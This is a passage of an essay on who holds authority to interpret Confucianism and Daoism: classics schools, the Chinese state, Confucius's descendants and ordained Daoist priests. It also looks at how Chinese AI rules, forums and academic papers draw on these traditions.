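The first public quarrel began in 2004, after Jiang Qing edited a twelve-volume anthology of classics for children to recite. Jiang held that the sages' books have an authority that ordinary people's reason is not qualified to judge. In the newspaper Southern Weekly, the historian Xue Yong called this kind of cultural conservatism a path to ignorance. Yao Zhongqiu, who writes as Qiufeng and later became a prominent New Confucian himself, replied that dismissing tradition in the name of modernity was the real obscurantism. The deeper issue is that Jiang's principle gives enormous power over readers to whoever selects and edits the sages' words, as Jiang had done for the anthology.

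By the 2010s most critics accepted that children should read the classics but objected to Wang Caigui's teaching method. Many were Confucian teachers who had tried it. Canglong Wang records complaints from scholars about bored pupils, corporal punishment and texts that children soon forgot. Xu Jianshun, a professor at Capital Normal University in Beijing, promoted chanting as a livelier and, he argued, more authentic practice. Reformers also appealed to the principle of teaching each student according to aptitude, which Confucius followed when he gave two disciples opposite advice in *Analects* 11.22.

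The critics seem to have won much of the argument. In autumn 2024 Canglong Wang collected recruitment advertisements from 27 schools with programmes lasting at least a year:

| What the schools advertised | Number of schools |
|---|---|
| Classical Chinese texts only | 9 |
| Classical texts and modern school subjects | 7 |
| Classical texts, modern subjects and traditional arts such as calligraphy | 11 |
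| Some interpretation of the memorised texts | 18 |
| Mathematics | 12 |
| English, as recitation or as ordinary lessons | 15 |

The sample is small, and advertisements show what a school wants parents to believe. Only eleven schools gave their size, and six had more than 50 pupils. Of the nine that gave a fee, six charged at least 30,000 yuan a year, so many ordinary people cannot afford the schools that claim to speak for them.

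Pressure from education officials may explain some of the change. In 2006 the Shanghai authorities declared Mengmutang, a full-time classics school, illegal because it had no approval and neglected the compulsory curriculum, but let it reopen after reforms. Similar schools then operated in a legal grey area until 2019, when press reports that Huaxia Academy in Jiangsu taught "female virtues" caused an outcry. Officials closed it, and the Ministry of Education stated that no classics class or private academy could replace compulsory schooling. Many pupils left and many schools closed. Local governments have since repeated the ban, including a Nanjing district in 2024. Canglong Wang expects the surviving schools to move closer to the state curriculum and lose some of their independence. An academy head who speaks publicly about Confucian education therefore has to consider the local education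 bureau.

### Mainland and Taiwan

Committed Confucians also disagree about whether their tradition needs its own political system. The five thinkers Xiao examined differ widely, but all say they practise "political Confucianism" and that the New Confucians of Hong Kong and Taiwan practise a Confucianism of the "heart-mind", concerned with inner moral life. Li Minghui, a Taiwanese philosopher who also studied under Mou Zongsan, attacked this division in an interview with the Shanghai news site The Paper in December 2014. He dismissed "mainland New Confucianism" as a label that a small circle around Jiang Qing had given itself. He argued that Confucians had always connected self-cultivation with government, and that the Taiwan side had not ignored politics. Zhang Junmai, one of its leading figures, drafted the constitution that the Republic of China adopted in 1946.

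Mainland scholars responded to Li's interview in print and then in person. At a dialogue between mainland and Taiwanese scholars, which Choi (2021) translated into Korean as *양안 신유가 대담*, Li named Gan Chunsong, Zeng Yi and Tang Wenming as participants who had written about the interview. The sharper critics, such as Zeng, argued that Taiwan's New Confucians had taken Western liberal democracy as their standard and trimmed Confucianism to fit it, and that Confucians should develop institutions from China's own history. Several mainland thinkers looked back to Kang Youwei, a reformer in the last years of the empire.

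Geography does not fully explain the split. Zheng Jiadong, a leading mainland scholar of New Confucianism, defends Mou Zongsan's moral idealism in *為什麼是牟宗三* ("Why Mou Zongsan") against colleagues who would reduce Confucianism to history and politics. If a user asked a chatbot whether Confucianism is compatible with democracy, Li Minghui would want it to say yes, while Jiang Qing would say that the popular vote is only one source of legitimacy and must yield to a higher one. Both men have given their lives to the tradition, so favoring commitment over book learning cannot decide between them.

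### What they have said about AI

A brief search in Chinese and English found no statement about AI by Wang Caigui or the Confucian schools, but other people have used ideas similar to theirs. *当技术挑战伦理，治理如何跟上*, by the journalist Wang Meihua (2026) in the overseas edition of the People's Daily, quotes the maxim that a book read a hundred times explains itself, and compares taking conclusions from AI to eating bread that someone else has chewed. Xinhua (2025) quoted a professor at a forum near Qufu that year, where participants discussed whether Confucius would embrace AI. Xi's *Good Education in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* recommends deep reading and cites the *Doctrine of the Mean*, one of the texts that *dujing* pupils recite, but Xi has no evident link to their schools.

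Some of the revivalists' likely views on AI follow from their methods. A chatbot that explains a line of Mencius to a nine-year-old does what Wang Caigui forbids. Canglong Wang observes that remote lessons during the pandemic weakened Confucian schools because pupils learn partly from a teacher's example in daily life, and a chatbot has no daily life for them to observe. The movement does not reject all machines, since some schools rely on playback devices. Its teachers would have to say whether they would accept an AI system that only recited, or one that corrected a pupil's recitation.

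A developer who reads only published work on AI and Confucianism will find the views of professors and journalists, and will learn about the revivalists mainly from the sociologists who study them. Wang Caigui and Jiang Qing have published books, but much of the movement's teaching takes place in classrooms, recorded lectures and WeChat messages. To learn what its members think, the developer would have to visit them, as Billioud and Thoraval did, and talk to teachers who have abandoned Wang Caigui's method as well as those who still follow it.

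## The case for states

When officials in Jiangsu closed Huaxia Academy, they used a power over Confucian teaching that Chinese governments have claimed for some two thousand years. In 136 BCE Emperor Wu of the Han dynasty made five classics the state's canon by appointing official scholars for them. In 51 BCE and again in 79 CE, an emperor summoned scholars who disagreed about the classics and gave the final ruling himself. These meetings are the closest Confucianism has come to having church councils. The civil service examinations later spread official rulings far beyond the court. A candidate who departed from Zhu Xi's commentaries risked failing, so ambitious men across the empire learned one interpretation whether or not they agreed with it.

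The court controlled worship too. The historian Kojima Tsuyoshi notes that local officials once had to conduct the sacrifices in Confucius temples themselves. Mizuguchi Takuju, who studied the temple in Taipei, cites another historian's remark that these temples embodied *daotong*, the transmission of the Way, yet rulers controlled them. Mizuguchi infers that regimes used them to display the Confucianism they considered correct. But an emperor who bowed to Confucius also accepted that he could be judged by a teaching he had not written, and his ministers quoted it when they criticized him.

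A government can also put an interpretation into practice. A seminar can publish a Confucian standard for care robots, but a government can make every manufacturer meet it, pay inspectors and change the rule when old people complain. Singapore's government put Confucian ethics into secondary schools in the 1980s. Governments also negotiate the international rules. Lianhe Zaobao, a Singapore newspaper, reported that in July 2026 China promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization, whose participants so far come mostly from the global South. If China makes a promise about AI there, other countries know whom to hold to it. Accountability is weaker inside China, where citizens cannot vote the Communist Party out and so have no ready way to withdraw their consent to its speaking for them.

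### From smashed statues to state ceremonies

The Party was hostile to Confucius for much of its history. In November 1966 Red Guards from Beijing smashed statues and inscribed stones at Qufu and dug up graves in his family's cemetery. In 1974 a national campaign denounced him together with Lin Biao, a dead marshal whom the Party accused of plotting against Mao. Officials began to restore Confucius's reputation after Mao's death in 1976. The International Confucian Association (ICA) opened in Beijing in 1994, and its first president, Gu Mu, had been a vice-premier.

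Xi Jinping went further than his predecessors. In November 2013, a year after he became Party leader, he visited Qufu, picked up two books about Confucius and said he would read them carefully. In September 2014 he addressed an ICA conference for Confucius's birthday and said Chinese Communists were neither historical nor cultural nihilists. On the Party's centenary in July 2021 he called for combining the basic tenets of Marxism with China's conditions and its "fine traditional culture".

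The word "fine" lets the Party decide which parts of the tradition qualify. The report to the Party congress of October 2022 listed ten classical phrases as examples of the best, including "the people are the foundation of the state", government by virtue and appointment on merit. The first of these limits rulers, in principle. None of the ten is about a minister's duty to contradict a ruler, though Confucius, Mencius and Xunzi all discussed it.

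The ICA now represents Confucianism in meetings with other traditions. Xinhua's *Islam-Confucianism dialogue highlights exchanges, mutual learning between civilizations* (2026) described one that the ICA hosted in Beijing that April with the International Islamic University Malaysia. Chen Lai, an ICA vice president and a leading historian of Confucian thought, told nearly 300 participants that Confucianism advocates "harmony without uniformity". Chen can defend that claim as a scholar, and his ICA office gives him an official platform. A company looking for a Confucian counterpart to the Vatican would probably find the ICA first.

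### Daniel Bell's "Confucian Communism"

Daniel Bell defends combining Marxism and Confucianism on philosophical grounds in *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction* (2026). He argues that China's mainstream political culture is officially Marxist but increasingly draws its legitimacy from Confucian values. He says Confucians and Marxists both want to free people from material necessity but disagree about what people should do next. Confucians believe the good life consists in humane and harmonious relationships, starting with the family, while Marx thought that under mature communism it would consist in creative work, with machines doing the socially necessary labour.

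Bell applies both ideals to three technologies. Confucians would welcome self-driving cars because families could talk on the way, and communists would welcome them because passengers could write or paint. Confucians would accept robot carers that give elderly or disabled people more good time with their families. But it would be dangerous for people to grow fond of the robots, so designers might make them ugly rather than cute. Bell is most reluctant about AI teachers. A Confucian teacher wins a student's trust, sets an example and shares meals, drinking and songs after class, so a machine is a second choice, for use where there is no human teacher. Communists would accept AI that helps students create, such as a tool that improves a composer's music.

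The suggestion about ugly robots is useful because an engineer could follow it now. Bell says less about cases where the Marxist and Confucian ideals conflict. Suppose a robot bathes an old man and his daughter uses the free hours to write a novel. This fits Marx's ideal, but a Confucian would ask whether she still sits with her father, and Pak-Hang Wong's argument about ritual suggests that the bathing itself was part of what she owed him. Bell's case also depends on his own reading of both traditions. No ministry has adopted his three proposals, and a government with the same two traditions could decide that cheap robot teachers matter more than songs after class.

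### The Nishan Forum

China's main official venue for Confucianism is the Nishan Forum on World Civilizations, named after the hill near Qufu where Confucius is said to have been born. The twelfth forum met on 28 and 29 September 2026. Xinhua's *2026尼山世界文明论坛在山东济宁开幕* ("2026 Nishan Forum opens in Jining, Shandong"; Gao and Shao, 2026) lists the hosts as the Shandong provincial government, the Ministry of Culture and Tourism, the State Council's office for overseas Chinese, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the ICA. The Vietnamese article *Thúc đẩy đối thoại giữa các nền văn minh trên thế giới* (Báo Mới, 2026) puts attendance at more than 340 guests from over 40 countries and territories, and lists the former vice-premier Sun Chunlan among the opening speakers.

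AI first became a sub-theme in 2024. The 2026 sub-theme was "AI and Great Unity", after the Confucian ideal of a world shared by all. Dazhong News, a Shandong state outlet, wrote that the aim was to bring "the humane love others" and "do not impose on others what you do not want yourself" into thinking about AI governance.

The speeches were more cautious than this. Xue Lan, who heads an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University, criticised fragmented institutions and incompatible safety standards. He said that China treats safety as a precondition of development and wants AI to stay under human control, and he recommended open-source models for developing countries. Wang Bo, a philosopher at Peking University, spoke about the *Book of Songs* and the Confucian tradition of the heart-mind, and argued that people have bodies and real feelings that machines can hardly replace. In China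 News Service's account, neither speaker used a Confucian text to support a policy proposal.

Dimitra Amarantidou, who teaches at Shandong University's institute for Confucian studies, said that Confucius has no answer for anyone who wants to know how to regulate rogue AI agents, according to Xinhua's *Scholars explore how Confucian wisdom illuminates challenges in AI age* (2026). She thought he could help people ask what it means to be human and remind them to keep humans at the centre. This modest claim is better than the one the forum's publicity made. It also implies that someone else has to write the rules for rogue agents, so the state's authority over AI policy comes from its being a government and owes little to Confucius.

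State media often join the two anyway. *Cina*, a story that the Italian agency Italpress carried with Xinhua, reports the Rome-based philosopher Riccardo Pozzo's view that the heart-mind unites moral conscience, values and ties to the world in a way that AI does not. The story then adds that his reflections recall China's people-centred approach to governing AI. Pozzo himself spoke about human dignity and inclusion, and none of his quoted remarks endorse Chinese regulation.

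On the forum's first day, Shandong's governor, Zhou Naixiang, read the address to Confucius at the annual state ceremony in the Qufu temple. The online version of the rite gained an "AI Confucian dialogue", according to China Review News Agency's *曲阜祭孔大典 紀念孔子誕辰2577周年* (2026) ("Qufu ceremony marks 2,577th anniversary of Confucius's birth"). Worshippers can therefore ask an official platform what Confucianism teaches and get an AI's answer. Whoever chose its model and texts is interpreting Confucius for the public, as Zhu Xi did in his commentaries, but without having to put their name to the interpretation.

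### A descendant's claim

A few weeks earlier, from 3 to 9 August, more than 30 scholars met at the Confucius Academy in Guiyang, in south-western China, to discuss the classics and the heart-mind school of Wang Yangming. The announced themes did not include AI. The academy's director, Dai Jianwei, is also its Party secretary and a deputy head of the ICA. Guizhou Radio and Television's *2026“中国心学与世界”东亚儒学对话媒体见面会在贵阳举行* (2026) ("Press meeting for the 2026 East Asian dialogue on Confucianism held in Guiyang") quoted one of his colleagues as saying that the meeting carried out ICA plans to raise the global influence of Chinese culture.

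Kung Tsui-chang, a 79th-generation descendant of Confucius, spoke on 7 August as president of the Confucius Foundation. *Connecting East Asia, Embracing the World* (Huanqiu.com, 2026) quoted him as saying that Confucianism offers wisdom for dialogue between civilisations. *Kong Chuichang Appointed Chief Honorary Director of Confucius Museum* (chinakongzi.cn, 2023), which uses the mainland spelling of his name, calls his organisation the Great Sage Confucius Foundation. It is separate from the older, state-backed China Confucius Foundation.

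Kung's grandfather, Kong Decheng, was the last Duke of Yansheng, a title emperors granted to the head of the family. The Republic of China abolished the dukedom in 1935 and made him Sacrificial Official to Confucius, an office the Republic kept after its government moved to Taiwan. Kung took over the office in 2009. Marschik (2017), in *Descendant of the Sage in China*, found that the holder's only legal duty is to offer the yearly sacrifice at the Taipei temple. The post was paid and had cabinet rank until 2008.

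The best argument for the claim by descent is that people with little else in common accept Confucius's heir. He performs the rite in Taipei, has led others in Qufu and holds honorary posts on the mainland. On the morning the 2026 Nishan Forum opened, he was at the dawn ceremony in Taipei, where the city's deputy mayor presided (United Daily News, *台北孔廟古禮紀念孔子誕辰2576週年 沖繩久米崇聖會來台致謝*, "Taipei temple marks 2,576th anniversary of Confucius's birth; Okinawan association gives thanks"). Taipei and Qufu number the anniversaries one year apart but honour the same heir. Marschik suggested that he could become the unifying symbol of a future united China.

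Being descended from Confucius is weak evidence that someone knows what he taught. Governments have largely decided who counts as the heir. Huang Huanyao, a Taiwanese writer, describes how each new dynasty sought out the senior descendant and gave him titles to show that it had inherited the Way. When invaders drove the Song court south in the 1120s, the descendant who held the title of duke went with it and settled in Quzhou, while the north's new rulers recognised a relative who had stayed behind. China Daily's *Kong Xiangkai* (2021) still described the director of the Quzhou temple as the "75th eldest grandson of Confucius". Under the Mongols, the historian Miya Noriko found, the duke issued papers certifying true descendants and told academies to pay for their lodging, food and books. He could therefore decide who belonged to the family, but examiners decided what Confucius had meant.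 The family is also very large, with more than two million names in the genealogy published in 2009, according to Focus Taiwan's *Confucius' family tree sets record for world's largest* (2015).

Confucius seems to have given his family no special teaching. In *Analects* 16.13 a disciple asks Confucius's son whether he has heard anything the others have not. The son recalls only that his father told him to study the *Songs* and the rites, and the disciple leaves pleased to learn that a gentleman keeps his son at a distance. Zhu Xi's *daotong* did include Confucius's grandson Zisi, but as a disciple's pupil whose teaching passed to Mencius. Later figures in the line were unrelated to the family. Kung has never held an office that would let him settle a dispute over the text. Liu Dongyi (2014) reported on a lecture Kung gave at Wuhan University, hosted by Guo Qiyong, the professor who had defended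 the son in the stolen-sheep passage. Even with Kung there, an argument about that passage would have depended on Guo's evidence.

Dai Jianwei conceded at Guiyang that scholars have reached no consensus on what Confucianism means today. He announced a regular forum of 50 scholars from China, its neighbours, Europe and America. The forum could gain some of the standing of a council if its members were free to disagree with their hosts. The organisers would presumably choose the members, which is a good reason to watch whether they invite back scholars who disagree with them.

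### "Harmony" in Chinese AI rules

Confucian vocabulary has entered China's official principles for AI. Di Toro (2026), in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, traces it through several documents, including a standards group's report of 2019, the *Ethical Norms* that a national committee issued in 2021 and a Foreign Ministry paper of 2022. She sees clear references to the Chinese philosophical tradition in them. Some of the same phrases have other sources as well:

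| Phrase | Document | Possible Confucian source | Another source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony; "human–computer harmony and friendliness" | 2021 | *Analects* 13.23, on harmony without conformity | Hu Jintao's "harmonious society" policy of 2004 |
| "People-centred" | 2021, 2022 | *Mencius* 7B14, which ranks the people above the ruler | The *Guanzi*, a book that later bibliographers classed as Legalist |
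| "AI for good" | 2019, 2022 | *Mencius* 2A8, on helping others to do good | The international slogan "AI for Good" |
| "Self-reflection and self-discipline" | 2021 | *Analects* 1.4, on daily self-examination | The Party's language about its members' conduct |

The words are therefore weak evidence of the documents' philosophy. Most of their specific demands, such as privacy, fairness, explainability and clear responsibility, would be familiar to EU policymakers, and the 2019 report reviewed foreign standards before it proposed its own. The Confucian reading adds more to the idea of harmony, provided that officials keep the word's classical meaning. Di Toro cites Chenyang Li, who describes harmony as a process of balancing differences that requires creative tension.

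China's binding rules use a different vocabulary. The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, do not mention Confucius. They apply to services for the public in mainland China and require providers to uphold "core socialist values". Harmony is one of the twelve values on the Party's list, alongside prosperity, democracy and patriotism. The measures also forbid content that incites subversion of state power or harms the country's image.

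A 2024 technical standard explains how companies should test for this. Violations of core socialist values come first in its list of 31 risks. Providers keep one bank of questions that a model should refuse and another that it should answer, and the second must cover Chinese culture, beliefs and history. A Chinese chatbot therefore has to discuss Confucius, within limits. If a student asks about *Mencius* 1B8, where Mencius says that killing the tyrant Zhou was punishing a mere fellow and not regicide, the chatbot can explain the passage as ancient history. If she asks whether it applies to a living leader, the ban on inciting subversion gives the company a strong reason to make the chatbot decline.

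### Obedience and remonstrance

That second question leads to the main objection to the state as interpreter, which is that rulers keep the parts of Confucianism that favour obedience and drop the duty to remonstrate with a superior. In 1394, for example, the founding emperor of the Ming dynasty had scholars cut 85 passages from *Mencius*, including much of its criticism of tyrants and the passage that ranks the people above the ruler, and barred examiners from using them. His son's government restored the full text within twenty years.

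The missing material, on criticising rulers, is central to Confucianism. When a disciple asks in *Analects* 14.22 how to serve a ruler, Confucius tells him not to deceive the ruler but to oppose him to his face. In 13.15 he says that if a ruler is wrong and nobody contradicts him, this alone may come close to ruining the state. In the *Zuo Commentary*, another classic, the minister Yan Ying compares harmony to a soup in which a cook balances different flavours. He says that a good minister points out what is wrong in a plan his ruler approves, and he compares simply agreeing to adding water to water. On this account, silencing critics destroys harmony. Chinese internet users have made a similar point for years by saying that a deleted post "has been harmonised".

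In *The Confucian Counsellor*, Dellios and Ferguson (2024) charge that China has been building AI with Legalist characteristics. The Legalists Shang Yang and Han Fei advised rulers to govern through clear laws, rewards and harsh punishments and to distrust moral persuasion. Confucius warns in *Analects* 2.3 that people governed by regulations and punishments will learn to evade them and feel no shame, while people led by virtue and ritual will correct themselves. Dellios and Ferguson argue that surveillance technology "artificially" harmonises society, and they propose a virtual Confucian counsellor to advise those who govern.

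A recent example seems to fit the charge. In June 2026 the Catholic news agency AsiaNews reported, in *China planning algorithm to control religions vs Magnifica Humanitas*, on an article published by China's religious affairs administration, which also supervises Daoist bodies. The article described a computing centre at Southeast University that would use generative AI to detect religious content at odds with the Party's line. AsiaNews is critical of Chinese religious policy, but its source for the plan is the administration's own publicity.

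Defenders of the state have three replies. The weakest is that Confucian governments always had penal codes. They did, and in *Analects* 13.3 Confucius assumes there will be punishments when he says that they go astray if ritual and music fail. But in 2.3 he criticizes rulers who rely on punishment to make people good, and filters that remove opinions come close to that.

The second reply is that many of the rules bind companies, and Confucians have long wanted officials to restrain people who put profit before what is right. In *China's Confucian AI vs America's oligarchic version*, the columnist Lo (2026) says that Chinese officials and bosses have shown responsibility towards citizens and workers, while American technology executives take AI wherever they like as long as they come out on top. This is a good argument for regulating developers in the public interest, but it does not help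 with the student's question about tyrants, because a government can protect workers and still forbid them to criticise it.

The third reply is the most Confucian. The *Book of Rites* says that a minister should not remonstrate openly, and should leave if the ruler ignores him three times. The imperial state had censors whose job was to criticise officials and sometimes the emperor. On this view, remonstrance belongs in official channels, and a chatbot that avoids public attacks on leaders is observing an old form of propriety. But the imperial record is mixed. In 1566 the Ming official Hai Rui wrote a memorial accusing the Jiajing emperor of neglecting the empire to seek immortality, and was imprisoned until the emperor died. Later Confucians admired Hai Rui, and his memorial still circulates.

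The third reply also requires a working channel for telling officials that they are wrong. China's rules restrict what companies' models may say to the public, but they don't require models to correct officials. The government could supply that channel by building the counsellor that Dellios and Ferguson propose, giving it the full text of *Mencius* and letting scholars outside the Party check how often it disagreed with officials.

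## The case for ordained Daoists

Chinese officials supervise Daoism as well as Confucianism, but Daoist priests trace their standing to ordination, which follows years of training under a master. They also preserve the Daoist canon, of which the two books best known abroad, the *Daodejing* and the *Zhuangzi*, are only a small part. Much of the rest consists of liturgies, revelations, rules of conduct and instructions for meditation and long life. Priests argue that people who have read only those two books, as many writers on AI seem to have, do not know Daoism.

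### Two orders and an empty office

According to tradition, the deified Laozi appeared to Zhang Daoling in what is now Sichuan in 142 CE and made him the first Celestial Master. Zhang's followers paid five pecks of rice to join, lived in parishes under officers called libationers, and for some decades governed a small state. The Zhengyi ("Orthodox Unity") order claims descent from this movement. Most of its priests marry, live at home and earn fees for funerals, exorcisms and the *jiao*, a communal offering that can last for days.

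The other main order, Quanzhen ("Complete Perfection"), took shape in Shandong around 1170 under Wang Chongyang. Its priests are celibate monks and nuns who practise inner alchemy, a form of meditation that treats the body's energies as the ingredients of an elixir. Their best-known monastery is the White Cloud Temple in Beijing.

At ordination, a Zhengyi priest receives a register, a document that lists the celestial officers he may summon. His rank determines which rites he may perform. Priests hold that a talisman, a written charm addressed to the spirits, has no force if its maker lacks this authority, and that even an exact copy made by an image generator would therefore have none. Quanzhen ordination centres on precepts, which candidates traditionally accept in three stages, with 300 in the middle stage. In mainland China, the government recognises only clergy certified by the official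 Daoist associations, so a master's approval is not enough for official recognition.

The Celestial Master is the nearest thing Daoism has had to a pope, and English writers have sometimes called him one. Emperors granted and altered the title, and the first Ming emperor abolished it, reportedly asking how Heaven could have a master. Zhang Yuanxian, the 64th holder by the family's count, died in 2008. At least six men have since claimed to succeed him, four on the mainland and two in Taiwan, and no religious council can choose between them. The dispute does less damage than a contested papacy would, because Zhengyi priests learn from local masters and Quanzhen monks do not depend on the Zhang family for ordination. But a company that wanted to consult the head of Daoism would first have to decide which claimant to recognize.

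### One Daoism or two

Many textbooks have said that Daoist religion, which they call *daojiao*, has little to do with Laozi's philosophy, which they call *daojia*. If they were right, priests would have a weak claim to interpret him.

The word *daojia* began as a label that historians of the Han dynasty used to classify books, and most specialists doubt that there was ever a "school" behind it (Robinet 2008, *Daojia*, in *The Encyclopedia of Taoism*). Fischer's *The Creation of Daoism* credits two Han scholars, Sima Tan and Liu Xin, with creating the tradition by grouping its texts. Laozi and Zhuangzi, if they existed, would not have called themselves Daoists.

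*Daojiao* means "teaching of the Way". Barrett (2008), in *Daojiao*, from the same encyclopedia, notes that early writers used the term for the classical teaching of the sages and that Buddhists used it for Buddhism. It became the common name of the Celestial Masters and other groups only in the fifth century, by which time they were competing with Buddhism for imperial favour. Buddhist critics answered that Laozi was an acceptable philosopher who had never offered a path to salvation. Zhu Xi later described a decline in two stages, from Laozi to the pursuit of immortality and then to rituals and prayers. Barrett thinks this account appealed to nineteenth-century Protestant missionaries because they told a similar story about Catholicism. Japanese scholars, influenced by the old Buddhist polemics, used *daojia* for the philosophers and *daojiao* for the religion.

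Russell Kirkland, a historian of Daoism at the University of Georgia, attacked the division between Daoist philosophy and Daoist religion in a 1997 lecture, *The Taoism of the Western Imagination and the Taoism of China*. He argued that Victorian translators such as James Legge learned about Daoism from Confucian informants who despised its priests. Together they dismissed two thousand years of Daoist religion as superstition and exempted only two ancient books from their contempt. Twentieth-century philosophers such as Fung Yu-lan then taught that the philosophy and the religion contradicted each other. Kirkland added that the division appeals to modern readers, who like a Daoism with no priests and no moral rules that might override their own wishes.

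Kirkland relies on Sivin's *On the word 'Taoist' as a source of perplexity* (1978) for the claim that nobody in premodern China made the distinction. Barrett's history supports this for the terms themselves, since Zhu Xi used *daojia* and *daojiao* as synonyms. But Buddhist critics were already separating the philosopher from the priests in the fifth century, so the idea is much older than Legge.

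Some scholars went further and limited the name "Daoist" to priests. In 1979 the historian Michel Strickmann proposed reserving "Taoist" for people who recognise Zhang Daoling's place in history, worship the pure emanations of the Dao and pass on their lore through secret rites. Louis Komjathy, a scholar and ordained Quanzhen priest, criticises Western enthusiasts in Patheos' *Daoism in America* (2015). He calls their beliefs "Popular Western Taoism" and thinks it absurd that some of them claim to have recovered a pure Daoism that the religion lost.

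The philosopher Amod Lele defends the other side in *No apologies for studying Laozi and Zhuangzi*, a 2013 post on the blog Love of All Wisdom. He points out that some people over the millennia have seen themselves as followers of Laozi and Zhuangzi together, and says that as a philosopher he is free to study those two. Strickmann's definition would leave such followers without a name. Kirkland himself distinguishes a "liturgical" Daoism, in which people reach the goal within a family and community, from a "mystical" one, in which they reach it as individuals. Robinet keeps a modest version of the old division. She suggests that *daojiao* differs from *daojia* mainly in seeking a connection with the sacred, through gods and spirits or through personal transcendence, while the ideas of *daojia* run through most of Daoist history.

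Robinet's position seems the most defensible. It allows a philosopher to write about Zhuangzi without consulting a priest, but it does not support presenting two ancient books as the whole of Daoism.

### Wu-wei in papers about AI

Engineers have found a use for the Daoist idea of *wu-wei*. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually adopts the behaviour that earns the most. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, object that a single number hides conflicts between values, and recommend keeping a separate score for each value. They then ask when systems should favour minimal, non-coercive interventions in the spirit of *wu-wei*, "rewarding low-impact, reversible actions that still meet goals".

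Suppose a warehouse robot finds a jammed conveyor belt. It could tear out the stuck boxes, or stop the belt and nudge them free. If it were scored separately for low impact, it could learn to nudge them, and its developer could see how much longer this took. That would be a sensible feature, but Ghasemi and Crowley's paper is a research agenda without experiments. It discusses *wu-wei* in one sentence, and the only Daoist reference in its bibliography is an article on the idea's influence in Vietnam.

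The *Daodejing* gives them some support. Chapter 60 compares governing a large state to cooking small fish, which commentators take as advice against too much interference. Support for reversibility is harder to find. A favourite illustration of effortless action is the cook in the *Zhuangzi* who carves oxen by following the gaps between the joints, so that his knife is still sharp after nineteen years. But carving an ox cannot be undone.

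*Toward Pluralizing Reflection in HCI through Daoism* (2026), a paper on human–computer interaction, gives a fuller account. It takes three features of *wu-wei* from earlier scholarship: leaving things alone when they run well, acting without selfish desire when action is necessary, and staying aligned with the Dao without imposing artificial control. The warehouse robot could manage the first. The second concerns motive, and an agent that nudges boxes for a reward seems a poor example of it. Ghasemi and Crowley raise a related doubt, asking whether an agent can follow ethical guidance without reducing it all to one reward again.

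The same paper on human–computer interaction holds that morality in *wu-wei* comes from emptying the self, not from prescriptive rules. The priests have a strong objection to this, because the earliest Celestial Masters read the *Daodejing* as a book of rules. Their commentary, the *Xiang'er*, survives in part in a manuscript from Dunhuang. Where chapter 37 says that the Dao does not act and yet leaves nothing undone, the *Xiang'er* explains that the Dao's nature is to do no evil. On chapter 36, it compares the precepts to a pool, the Dao to the water and people to fish, who die if they leave it. Robinet remarks that this commentary appropriated the *Daodejing* "without much regard for its many possible meanings", and a philologist would probably agree, but it shows how an organised Daoist community understood *wu-wei* about eighteen hundred years ago. A developer who followed it would tell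 a machine to do no wrong, and would then need the precepts to explain what counts as wrong.

The precepts are often specific. An early set of 180, addressed to the libationers, forbids them to fell trees without good reason, throw poison into rivers and lakes, drain marshes or dig up hibernating animals in winter. Someone who based a Daoist ethics of AI on this list might first ask where a company builds its data centres and what happens to the water, and would have less to say about how gently a robot moves boxes.

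Other papers use more Daoist vocabulary but still leave out the practice. *Alternative AI Philosophy* (2026), on AI in education, contrasts *wu-wei* with *youwei*, deliberate and forced action, and argues that teachers, learners and AI should each fulfil the role proper to their nature. It likens the effort to understand AI in education to *xiuzhen*, "cultivating reality", which it treats as continual attunement to something that no one can fully grasp. The same word appears in the titles of charts that Daoists use for inner alchemy. According to the abstract on the Three Pines Press website, Liu Kangle's *Charting Internal Alchemy* (2025) describes one that the abbot of a monastery in Shaanxi commissioned in 1935, which shows the "fire phasing" by which an adept refines the energies of the body. *Xiuzhen* in that monastery was bodily training under a master, which the education paper leaves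 out while keeping the idea of endless effort.

*AI-Powered Depression Treatment*, by He of the University of Macau, explicitly uses the philosophy of Daoism (*daojia*), not the religion, to examine chatbots for depression, especially patients' over-dependence on them and the question of who is responsible for harm. Daoist longevity practice would add questions about how the patient sleeps, eats and breathes, and whether hours of typing make these worse.

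There is little evidence in print for a Taiwanese newspaper column's claim that Daoist specialists are interested in AI. UDN's *歐美AI領域對於中華文化的注視* ("Western AI circles turn to Chinese culture") claims that in 2026 the *Journal of Daoist Studies* devoted a discussion to AI and offered *wu-wei*, naturalness, harmony and restraint as an alternative framework for AI ethics. It reduces Daoism's contribution to one word, "stopping", meaning that an AI system should hold back when appropriate. The columnist names no article. Three Pines Press lists fourteen pieces in the journal's 2026 contents. None has AI in its title, and the abstracts of the six main articles don't mention it. Their subjects include fasting, acupuncture points, taijiquan, the lute as a means of self-cultivation and Daoist images of death, which suggests that people who study or practise Daoism are currently more interested in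 the body than in AI.

### The Hangzhou forum

Daoist organisations made their own statement about technology in November 2026, at the sixth International Daoism Forum in Hangzhou. According to Xinhua's *Int'l Daoism Forum closes with call for cultural dialogue, ethical technology* (2026), about 500 Daoist representatives, experts and scholars from 46 countries and regions attended. The World Federation of Daoism and the China Religious Culture Communication Association hosted the forum, and technological development was one of its five topics.

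The closing declaration urged Daoist communities to "promote the ethical development of digital technologies". It also asked them to use traditional teachings to support physical and mental health, uphold simplicity, help people in need and train practitioners who can work across cultures. Yu Zongshi, a vice president of China's Daoist association, read it in Chinese, and Fabrice Jordan, who heads the Swiss association, read it in English. Xinhua's report does not explain what would make a digital technology ethical, so the declaration as reported gives developers less guidance than the ban on poisoning rivers does.

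Party officials were prominent at the opening. Lianhe Zaobao reported that Wang Huning, a member of the Party's top leadership body, sent a letter saying that the five earlier forums had succeeded with the government's strong support. Li Ganjie, head of the United Front Work Department, which oversees religious affairs for the Party, gave a speech and met some of the guests beforehand. The federation dates only from the previous forum, in 2023, when its new council chose Li Guangfu, the chairman of the Chinese association, as its head, according to the Russian news agency TASS.

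None of this makes the declaration insincere, and Jordan's part in it shows that Daoists outside China were willing to sign it. But the officials who supervise the Chinese clergy also helped decide the setting in which the clergy spoke, and the declaration contains nothing that would inconvenience a government. A precept against draining marshes might inconvenience one if someone applied it to a planned data centre.

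### How far ordination reaches

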